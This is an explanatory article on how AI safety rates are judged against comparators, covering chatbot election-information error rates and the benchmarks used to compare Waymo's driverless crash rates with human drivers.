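# What AI safety rates are compared with: human drivers, human professionals, earlier models and absolute limits

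## What does a safety rate mean without something to compare it with?

A safety rate is the number of harmful or mistaken events divided by the amount of activity that produced them. For driverless cars, it is usually crashes per million miles. For language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it may be the share of answers that are false, dangerous or deceptive. People judge such a rate by comparing it with a second number, the comparator. This can be the rate at which humans make the same mistake, the rate of an earlier or competing system, or a maximum set in advance. The same rate can look like progress or failure depending on the comparator.

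For example, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections, which McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), gave the main figures in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. The testers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were questions people do ask.

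One wrong answer in seven sounds bad, but the announcement compares the chatbots only with each other, so readers can't tell from it how bad that rate is.

A telephone helpline offers one human comparison. Staff from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2025) called the national tax agency with general questions. Agents answered accurately 17% of the time on individual tax and just over 54% of the time on business tax or benefits. Chatbots that are right 86% of the time score much higher, but the comparison is poor because tax questions differ from voting questions. The audit also rested on only 167 calls, according to Wealth Professional's *Tax filing preparation body slams CRA following scathing auditor general report* (2025). It still shows that human help can be wrong very often.

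The 13.9% rate looks different when compared with the rates for earlier chatbots. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by an American democracy group, found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in September and October 2025, and none in a second round in January and February 2026. Against those results, 13.9% is worse. But it is a large improvement on an early-2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, in which raters judged about half of the chatbots' election answers inaccurate. These tests used different questions and covered different chatbots. ChatGPT alone gave wrong or outdated information in one voting answer in ten in October 2026, close to the 8.2% States United had found a year earlier.

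A rate can also be compared with a fixed limit. Gardner argued that AI systems that cannot get simple facts right should not be supplying them, which implies a tolerance near zero. The announcement gives separate rates on voting questions for three chatbots (Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT), and all three far exceed that limit.

### Rates, ratios and differences

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the trouble lies in what goes into it.

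rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity over which events are counted, measured in units such as miles, medical cases, answers or conversation turns. The choice of unit affects how safe a system looks. If a chatbot errs in 2% of answers, and its errors are independent, about a third of the people who ask it twenty questions will get at least one wrong answer. People can also disagree about what to include in the exposure, such as questions the chatbot doesn't answer. In the October test, Gardner reported, 32% of answers to Spanish voting questions were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If a chatbot refuses 32 out of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, its error rate is 10% of all the questions, or nearly 15% of those it answered.

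Two measures then compare the system with its comparator:

rate ratio = system's rate ÷ comparator's rate

rate difference = system's rate − comparator's rate

A ratio of 1 means the system and what it is compared with perform equally, and a ratio below 1 means the system does better. A ratio of 0.2 can also be stated as "eighty percent fewer crashes", and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, reports its crash rates as percentages like this. The difference between the two rates keeps their units, so it gives the extra or avoided events per mile or per answer.

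In an invented example, an advice chatbot makes 30 harmful errors in 20,000 conversations, and the human helpline it might replace makes 45 in 15,000 calls. The chatbot's rate is 1.5 per thousand conversations, and the helpline's is 3.0 per thousand calls. The ratio of the chatbot's rate to the helpline's is 0.5, and the difference is 1.5 fewer harmful errors per thousand conversations.

Chance could have produced some of that gap. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When events are rare and independent, a standard approximation for the ratio is:

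interval = ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the two counts of events. With 30 and 45, the square root is 0.236 and the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.79. The chatbot is very probably better, but it is uncertain whether it removes a fifth of the errors or two thirds of them. If the study were a fifth of the size, with 6 errors in 4,000 conversations and 9 in 3,000 calls, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the interval would run from 0.18 to 1.40, and the chatbot could well be worse. The formula for the width doesn't include exposure, so the ratio remains very uncertain when even a very long record contains only a handful of events.

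Published error rates are often too uncertain to show which of two systems is better. States United's percentages imply 23 faulty answers out of 281 for ChatGPT and 15 out of 216 for Google AI. The ratio of the two rates is 1.18, with an interval from about 0.6 to 2.3, so the study doesn't show which is more accurate. The formula for this interval doesn't work when there are no errors, so States United's later finding of no errors in 402 answers needs a different method. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the number of answers, which here is about 0.7%. An interval for the 13.9% figure can't be calculated from the announcement, which gives a total of 151,872 answers for the whole project but no count for the October voting questions.

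A ratio alone can also hide how much is at stake. Suppose two new chatbots each have twice the harmful-error rate of the service they replace. The first goes from one error in ten million conversations to two, which adds one error over ten million conversations. The second goes from three per thousand to six, which adds 30,000 errors over the same number. A headline calling the first "twice as dangerous" would alarm people over almost nothing, unless the error were catastrophic. People who read that the second chatbot's error rate was "up by 0.3 percentage points" would be wrongly reassured. The ratio is the better guide to how well a system performs its task, but anyone deciding whether to deploy it also needs the difference between the rates, multiplied by the expected use and weighted by how much harm each error does.

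### The comparators in use

Arguments about AI safety repeatedly use eight standards of comparison. Each helps answer a different practical question, which is one reason people who agree on the measurements can still judge a system's safety differently.

| Comparator | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| The average human, including the tired, the drunk and the untrained | Whether replacing people across the board would reduce the total number of harmful events |
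| The careful human, who performs the task as a competent and attentive person should | Whether a regulator should approve the system, or a court should find fault with it |
| The professional | Whether an organization should move a task from its trained staff to the system |
| The professional with tools, such as search, reference works or the AI system itself | Whether the system should work alone or assist the staff |
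| Doing nothing | Whether to offer the system to people who would otherwise get no help |
| The earlier model | Whether a developer should replace its current model with the new one |
| The rival model | Which of the available systems a buyer or user should choose |
| The absolute limit, a maximum that takes no account of how anyone else performs | Whether anybody should deploy the system at all |

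In the October voting test, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, a little over three times ChatGPT's rate. The test is mainly useful for choosing between chatbots, since it doesn't show whether a voter should ask either of them. An election office deciding whether to put a chatbot on its website would learn more by comparing the chatbot's error rate with that of its telephone staff.

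### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison needs more than the right kind of comparator. Both rates should count the same events, be based on equally complete records and come from the same conditions. The comparator should also be what people would use if the system were not there. Each of these four requirements is hard to meet when comparing answers about elections.

Two error rates are comparable only if they count the same things as errors. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They found 29% of the English answers incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Without the incomplete answers, the figure was 12%. If a hypothetical helpline erred in 20% of calls under either definition, the chatbots would do better than the helpline on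 the narrow definition and worse on the broad one. The narrow definition isn't obviously the right one, because the "incomplete" category includes answers that omit a required step, which could cause a voter to lose their vote. The gap was wider in a Forum AI study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI failed 90% of election answers on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. States United reported a 0% error rate, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor.

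Two error rates can be compared fairly only if errors were recorded equally completely for both. Researchers who test chatbots check every answer in their sample. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, wrote out full correct answers from official sources beforehand, and seven analysts then coded the responses by hand. Hardly any human service is checked this thoroughly. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score at the Canadian tax agency, so the agency's own staff evaluations would be a weak basis for an error rate. The auditors calculated theirs from test calls. Underreporting, the share of real events that never reaches the records, can reverse a result. Suppose a helpline gives wrong answers in 10% of calls, but callers notice and report only a tenth of them. Its recorded error rate is 1%. A chatbot with a fully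 checked error rate of 5% then appears five times worse, although its true error rate is half the helpline's.

A fair comparison uses the same conditions, because difficulty varies with place, language and product version. De la Fuente and colleagues picked their ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and they warn against reading their results as a national estimate. The rate of outdated and inaccurate answers was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. The researchers also queried five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the same issue about the October test. It told McQue that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web.

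Conditions can also change within a single study. States United covered six states in its first round and three in its second. In early February 2026, partway through the second round, Google AI began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. All 79 responses from one of the study's three test setups took this form. A list of links contains almost no factual claims that could be wrong, so part of Google's improvement to 0% may have come about because it stopped answering. That cannot explain ChatGPT's 0%, because ChatGPT kept writing full answers.

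One possible comparator is what people would use if they didn't have the chatbot. A voter would probably use a search engine or the state's election website rather than call an election lawyer, and those two sources differ greatly in quality. States United favors the official site because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it. Few chatbots would be more accurate than that site, but the comparison applies only to voters who would have gone there.

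Search is the less demanding standard, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) measured it directly. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The chatbots left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often than ordinary results. Google objected that such queries are rare. That is a fair point about typical use, but it applies to both sides of the comparison.

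A page of links and a written answer can't fail in the same way, so NPR defined failure separately for each. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically, so one sound link was enough to pass, even if most users would never have clicked on it. This rule probably favored search engines. The chatbots still did better than search, so their advantage looks fairly solid. The AI summaries' poor result is less certain, because a stricter rule for search might have narrowed or closed the gap.

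## How is a driverless fleet compared fairly with human drivers?

Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because different people keep them for different purposes. A company that runs driverless cars must tell the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about minor bumps that a human driver wouldn't report to anyone. Its cars also drive in only a few cities, while national statistics cover every road in the country. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), dividing crashes by mileage is not enough to make a comparison valid, which also depends on how researchers calculate the human crash rate and on where and in what conditions the cars drive.

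Researchers call that human figure the benchmark. Waymo's own staff have done much of the work on it, but they used public records, so outsiders can check the steps.

### From police records to a benchmark

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, set out the method Waymo still uses. They took crashes from 2022 police records and miles from government traffic estimates, then removed the vehicles and roads that had no counterpart in a driverless taxi service. The table shows the human crash rate at each step. The top row is their published crash counts divided by their mileage.

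| Human rate per million miles, 2022 | United States | Phoenix area | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in police records | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| Vehicles involved in those crashes | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 |
| Cars, vans and light trucks only | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 |
| Surface streets only | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 |
| Only crashes with a reported injury | 1.21 | 1.24 | 3.98 |
| Unreported injury crashes added | 1.76 | 1.81 | 5.82 |

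A driverless company counts how often its own cars crash over the miles they drove, so the human rate has to count every vehicle in a crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average police-recorded crash involves 1.78 vehicles, so counting crashes instead of vehicles makes human drivers look safer by that factor. Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in five earlier publications.

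Removing heavy trucks and motorcycles from the human data barely changes the crash rate. Freeway driving is also removed, because Waymo's public service at the time ran only on surface streets. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so removing them raises the human rate by 19% nationally and by 33% in San Francisco.

Researchers then have to choose which crashes to count, because reporting rules differ. Police expect a report when damage exceeds $1,000 in California or $300 in Arizona, and in Pennsylvania only when a vehicle needs a tow. The federal order on automated vehicles long required companies to report any property damage. Waymo therefore concentrates on three outcomes that both police and company records capture reasonably well: any reported injury, an inflated airbag, and a death or serious injury. It counts harm to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and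 people in other vehicles, regardless of who was at fault.

Scanlon and colleagues advise against using towing as a sign of a bad crash, because a driverless car with a damaged sensor may need a tow after a bump from which a human would drive home. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was.

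Severe crashes are better documented, but they are so rare that measuring their rate takes many miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet with half the human crash rate would have to drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The distance is about 15 million miles for injury crashes, 240 million for serious injuries and roughly 1.45 billion for deaths.

### Crashes that nobody reports

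Many people never tell the police about a crash, even one in which somebody was hurt. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), whose estimates for NHTSA combine a telephone survey with insurance and police records, put the unreported share at 32% for injury crashes and about 60% for crashes that only damage property. If u is the share that goes unreported, the correction is:

true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − u)

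If u, the share of injury crashes missing from police records, is 0.32, correcting for it raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Scanlon and colleagues did not correct the rate of fatal crashes because they assumed police record all of them.

The 32% is a national estimate that draws on data more than a decade old, and underreporting varies from place to place. San Francisco's health department matched hospital records with police reports and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that nationally, police reports miss only 6% of seriously injured people. The two sources define severity differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, Waymo doesn't correct its serious-injury benchmark for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer on that measure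 than they are.

The correction is hardly usable for minor damage because the estimates vary so widely. Blanco and colleagues (2016) used data from cars fitted with cameras and sensors to estimate that drivers fail to report 84% of the property-damage crashes they should report. San Francisco drivers have 10.5 or 17.6 crashes of any kind per million miles, depending on the estimate used. Flannagan and colleagues (2023) combined similar recordings with insurance data, mostly for ride-hailing drivers in the city, and estimated 64.9. A driverless fleet with 15 crashes per million miles would have more crashes than human drivers by the first figure, slightly fewer by the second and less than a quarter as many by the third.

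### Matching the streets

A county average can mislead even after all this, because some parts of a city are far more dangerous than others and a taxi fleet goes where its passengers are. Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, deal with this by reweighting the human rate. They divide the map into small cells, work out the human crash rate in each, and average those rates according to where the fleet drives:

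reweighted benchmark = sum over all cells of (fleet's share of miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

In an invented city, people crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and they do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, so the city average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2, or 5.6. If the fleet crashes 4 times per million miles, it looks 25% worse than human drivers when compared with the city average, but it is 29% better than people driving in the same places.

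The adjustment can also make a company's safety record look worse. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, summarizes what Chen and colleagues found for one fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, so the unadjusted county benchmark would have overstated its safety. After the commercial launch, its routes carried over 30% more risk than the average.

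Waymo publishes its mileage by map cell alongside the human crashes and miles, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Adjusting the human benchmark for where Waymo drives seems to have little effect on its current results. San Francisco's injury benchmark is now 6.71 per million miles, compared with the 5.82 that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for the whole county in 2022. With the older figure, which also reflects a different year, Waymo's reduction there would be 88% instead of 90%.

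### The RAVE checklist

Several groups that evaluate driverless fleets have agreed on fifteen recommendations for a sound comparison, published in *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024; RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). They ask researchers to count comparable crashes over comparable miles, state the uncertainty, describe the work in enough detail for others to repeat it, and be cautious about drawing conclusions on severe crashes from minor ones. They also prefer crashes per mile to miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

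Perhaps the most useful recommendation is that, where a bias may remain, researchers should either show how the result changes under other assumptions or choose the assumption that makes the driverless car look worse. With the second approach, readers can conclude that the car is at least as safe as the study found.

Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, including Waymo. The others came from universities, insurers and research institutes, including two from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that car insurers fund. The checklist has prompted work on an international standard.

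### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The rate ratio is 0.18, which means 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. The rate difference is 3.1 per million miles, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance than human drivers would have had.

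The right-hand column below removes the 32% correction from the benchmark, so that human drivers answer only for the crashes in police records.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 74% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
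| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |

Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68). Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 26% of that, a reduction of 74%, which is about eight percentage points less than the headline figure. Chance has a smaller effect. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes, enough to give a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 79% to 85%. This interval is calculated as if the benchmark were exact, and Waymo acknowledges that it is hard to calculate one for the correction itself.

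The uncorrected figure is a sensible lower bound, since it assumes that human drivers report every injury crash. Even on that assumption, the two rates would be equal only if Waymo had missed almost three quarters of its own injury crashes. That is very unlikely, because its cars record their surroundings all the time and the company is legally required to report crashes. Scanlon and colleagues recommended in their benchmark paper that studies consider both the corrected and uncorrected figures. The main tables on Waymo's site give only the corrected figures. The difference is largest in Los Angeles, where the reduction falls from about two thirds to a half without the correction.

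Location has a greater effect. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the Phoenix human rate of 1.95 would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%. Comparing Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.56 with the San Francisco human rate of 6.71 would give 92% instead of 71%. The national average is misleading for the same reason. Against the 2022 figure of 1.76, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 62%.

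The San Francisco area also accounts for nearly three fifths of the 841 avoided crashes, although Waymo drives only 30% of its miles there, because the human crash rate is so high. In the other four places together, the reduction is about 73%, or 60% without the correction. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all of these checks, but the exact figure of 82% depends on the mix of cities and on an old national estimate.

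The airbag comparison is useful because it involves no correction for underreporting. Waymo's cars were in 0.29 crashes per million miles in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, against a benchmark of 1.61, which is again 82% fewer. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% fewer, with about three against 58 expected from the benchmark. One or two more would change that percentage noticeably, but the rate would still be far below the benchmark.

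Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with airbag deployment and with serious injury. The fleet did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types studied, and its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The advantage still varies by crash type in the newer data. Waymo counts 15 intersection injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404, but 88 front-to-rear ones where it predicts 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

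### An independent count

All of these analyses come from Waymo. In July 2026 IIHS published its own analysis, led by Eric Teoh, who co-wrote the RAVE checklist. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers started from the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases where the automation was not engaged or no real crash had occurred.

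That left 736 crashes. The researchers then judged, crash by crash, whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. An inflated airbag always counted as reportable, while a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not. They judged only 22% of the crashes reportable. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them during about 50 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers compared that rate with the rate over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

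Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall. They had 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024 and the sample was small.

Without the screening, Waymo would appear to crash more than twice as often as human drivers instead of a third as often. Jang found 455 driverless Waymo incidents in the same federal files for the same four years, after cleaning the records somewhat differently. Over 50 million miles, that is about 9 incidents per million miles, compared with a human rate of about 4 implied by IIHS's figures.

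Most of the gap between 68% and 82% comes from counting different things. IIHS's overall figure includes crashes that only damaged property, and there the fleet's advantage is smaller. For injury crashes alone IIHS found 81% fewer, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The same pattern appeared in Waymo's earlier data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. (Jang cites the injury figure from the journal version as 80%.)

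The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the two groups corrected for underreporting by adjusting opposite sides of the comparison. Waymo raises the human rate to include unreported crashes, whereas IIHS counts only the fleet crashes that a person would probably have reported. IIHS's method depends on judgment, and Waymo's depends on a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Large errors in both methods would be unlikely to produce the same answer, though it's possible, partly because the periods also differ.

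San Francisco is harder to explain, with 35% fewer crashes in one analysis and 90% fewer injury crashes in the other. Gaps in the city's police data could be part of the reason. California does not require its police forces to pass on reports of crashes that only damaged property, and some pass on few or none. In Scanlon and colleagues' 2022 data, 68% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco involved injuries, compared with 29% in both Phoenix and the country as a whole. Either San Francisco's crashes are unusually harmful or many of the minor ones are missing. If IIHS's human crash rate for the city has the same gap, local drivers look safer than they are in comparisons that include minor crashes, but comparisons limited to injury crashes are unaffected. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the riskier streets its taxis use, but that adjustment is far too small to explain the difference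 between the two analyses.

### What remains unmatched

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them for a statistical test, so the 82% applies only to surface streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since provided human benchmarks for freeways in several urban areas. A comparison for those freeways can follow once Waymo has driven enough miles on them.

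Waymo's current benchmark also isn't matched for time of day. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the benchmark's mileage data are annual averages, which don't show what time of day people drove. A fair benchmark would be higher for a taxi service that is busy on weekend nights than for one that is busy at midday. The 2022 national rate was 18 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion surface-street miles. At that rate, about five human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because so few expected events are not enough for a firm conclusion.

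The comparison is weakest for minor crashes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Nobody has a reliable count of how often human drivers have such minor collisions. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes of every severity in their 7.1-million-mile study but urged caution about the results, some of which showed no significant difference.

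The comparison leaves out some crashes that a driverless car helps to cause. If a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the federal order may require a report, but Waymo's analysis excludes the crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The company says it does this because police records don't list untouched human-driven vehicles either. The exclusion keeps the comparison consistent, but it ignores this kind of harm from both driverless cars and human drivers.

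Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a driverless taxi without passengers has fewer people to injure. Jang found no passenger in 52% of driverless crashes, close to IIHS's estimate of about 48%. Among driverless crashes above a minimum severity, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty seats explain about 42% of the apparent gap. Part of Waymo's advantage on injuries must therefore come from having no driver to hurt and often no passenger. That benefits public safety, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The same 82% reduction appears in the airbag figures, which are a better guide to the driving because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

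The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, and whether a driverless car should have to beat a better-than-average driver is a separate question.

The comparison can't be made for any company except Waymo. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and when Scanlon and colleagues wrote their paper on scientific consensus, they knew of no other company that had released both in usable form. IIHS judged 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes to be police-reportable but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

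### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang included those companies by comparing only what types of crashes automated vehicles and people have, which requires just each type's share of all crashes. If single-vehicle crashes made up 20 of every 100 human crashes and 5 of every 100 driverless ones, the ratio of the shares would be 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if the driverless fleet crashed ten times as often, so the method cannot show whether a fleet is safer overall.

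Of the 2,450 usable incidents in the federal files, 828 happened in 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers was available. Operators describe each crash in free text, and Jang used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort these descriptions into the categories used in the human data. To account for minor crashes, he repeated the analysis under five definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that held under all five.

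Two types of crash made up a smaller share of the driverless fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definition, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times. The single-vehicle result is more reliable. Where Jang could check the language model's classifications against coded fields in the reports, the model had put too many crashes in that category, which would have hidden part of the difference. The reports have no coded field for turns across a path, so that result depends more on the model's classifications. Both results fit the mileage-based findings, in which Waymo's largest reductions include intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

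Jang also tried to approximate a rate by finding a substitute for miles. The method, quasi-induced exposure, assumes that other drivers hit a vehicle from behind roughly in proportion to its time on the road, so the number of these hits can stand in for a fleet's mileage. Among human drivers, rear-end crashes involve one striking vehicle for every one struck, a ratio of 1. For driverless vehicles the ratio was 0.121, or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23.

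Jang used the coded fields for this calculation rather than the language model's classifications. The fields identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. The model identified only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the wording of the crash descriptions, which the operators write themselves.

The larger doubt is whether the assumption holds for driverless cars. If they brake abruptly and other drivers hit them more often because of it, the struck count overstates their time on the road, and the ratio makes them look safer than they are. Scanlon and colleagues, in the consensus paper, consider the method probably unsuitable for automated vehicles, and point out that rear-end crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo differ in their mechanics from those among human drivers. Jang checked for this problem by measuring how often the struck or striking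 vehicle was stationary. In rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary 52% of the time and human-driven ones 65%, which does not suggest unusual stopping. But this check would not detect a car that brakes sharply while still moving.

The method has also provided little evidence so far about the companies it was meant to include. Under Jang's broader definition of driverless operation, Waymo accounts for 79% of the incidents, and without Waymo the interval for the rear-end ratio runs from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' cars seem to be rear-ended more often than they rear-end others, but their crash rates per mile will remain unknown until they publish their mileage.

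## How did mismatched benchmarks mislead early vehicle comparisons?

Many of the corrections now standard for driverless fleets address mistakes in earlier comparisons. In October 2015, *Are Self-Driving Cars More or Less Crash-Prone?* (Crowe, 2015), an article on a robotics trade site, reported that self-driving cars crashed nearly five times as often as human-driven ones. Three months later, Virginia Tech's *National crash rate for conventional vehicles higher than crash rate of self-driving* (2016) reported the opposite. Both articles described almost the same record of 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, nearly all of them driven by the Google test cars that later became Waymo's fleet. The rankings differed because the researchers had compared this record with different human crash rates.

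### Google's test fleet

The "nearly five times" figure came from *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015), which compiled the public records of Google, Delphi and Audi. The three companies' cars had crashed 11 times in 1,214,626 miles in self-driving mode, or 9.1 times per million miles. The national rate for human drivers in 2013 was 1.9 per million miles.

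The self-driving rate included every crash, however slight, because California required companies testing self-driving cars to report them all, while the human rate included only crashes in police reports. At the time, estimates of the share of ordinary crashes that go unreported ranged from 15.4% to 59.7%, according to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Many of the test fleet's 11 crashes were of a kind that drivers often settle between themselves. In eight, the self-driving car was standing still or moving at no more than five miles per hour, and in nine, nobody was injured.

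Schoettle and Sivak corrected the human drivers' crash rate for unreported crashes, which raised it from 1.9 to 4.1 and cut the ratio of the fleet's rate to the human rate from 4.8 to 2.2. The fleet had so few crashes that its 95% interval was wide, from 4.5 to 16.3, and overlapped the human drivers' interval of 3.5 to 4.7. They concluded that the fleet's true rate might be lower than that of human drivers. Crowe's article opened with the uncorrected figure.

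Even the corrected comparison was biased against the test cars. Goodall (2021) points out in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that the fleet's 9.1 included bumps that caused no damage, which no correction for unreported crashes adds to the human rate. The national rate also includes freeways, whereas Google drove mainly on local roads in Mountain View, California. In addition, the 1.9 is a rate of crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Multiplying 4.1 by the 2022 average of 1.78 vehicles per crash gives about 7.3, a rough figure that would lower the ratio to about 1.25.

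In the Google-commissioned study *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2016) also removed minor crashes from the fleet's record. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1,266,611 self-driving miles, and the researchers judged four of them serious enough to report to the police, mainly because of the damage or the force of the impact. That gave the fleet a rate of 3.2 crashes per million miles, about two thirds higher than the 1.92 that human drivers reported. But the fleet's figure included crashes that should have been reported even if they weren't, while the human figure left those out. Once the researchers added an estimate of the missing human crashes, the human rate rose to 4.2, and the fleet's rate was about a quarter lower.

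The result was uncertain because the interval for the fleet, 0.4 to 11.4, contained the entire interval for human drivers, 2.8 to 9.9. Virginia Tech acknowledged in its announcement that there were too few severe crashes for strong confidence. Blanco and colleagues had firmer evidence on minor crashes, for which they used SHRP 2, a study that used cameras and sensors to record about 3,500 people driving their own cars. The human rate for crashes of every severity was 20.2 per million miles, compared with 8.8 for Google's cars.

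The 20.2 figure is adjusted for age, because the study had recruited many young and elderly drivers, who crash more. The unadjusted rate was 26.8. Teoh and Kidd's *Rage against the machine?* (2017) made a similar comparison and found rates of 27.6 for human drivers and 9.7 for Google's cars. According to Goodall, it apparently left out the age correction, an error that made the self-driving cars look safer by comparison.

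Teoh and Kidd's main comparison matched location, setting Google's rate of police-reportable crashes in California, 2.19 per million miles, against Mountain View's police-reported rate of 6.06. Google's rate was 64% lower, but chance could explain the difference, because the confidence interval for Google's rate, 0.44 to 6.39, includes 6.06. The interval's width implies that Google's rate was based on three crashes in about 1.37 million miles. The comparison was also still biased against Google, because it counted every Google crash that met the reporting threshold but only those human crashes that drivers had reported. Goodall's review lists another comparison from the same paper, in which Google's rate was 4.57 against a police-reported 3.59.

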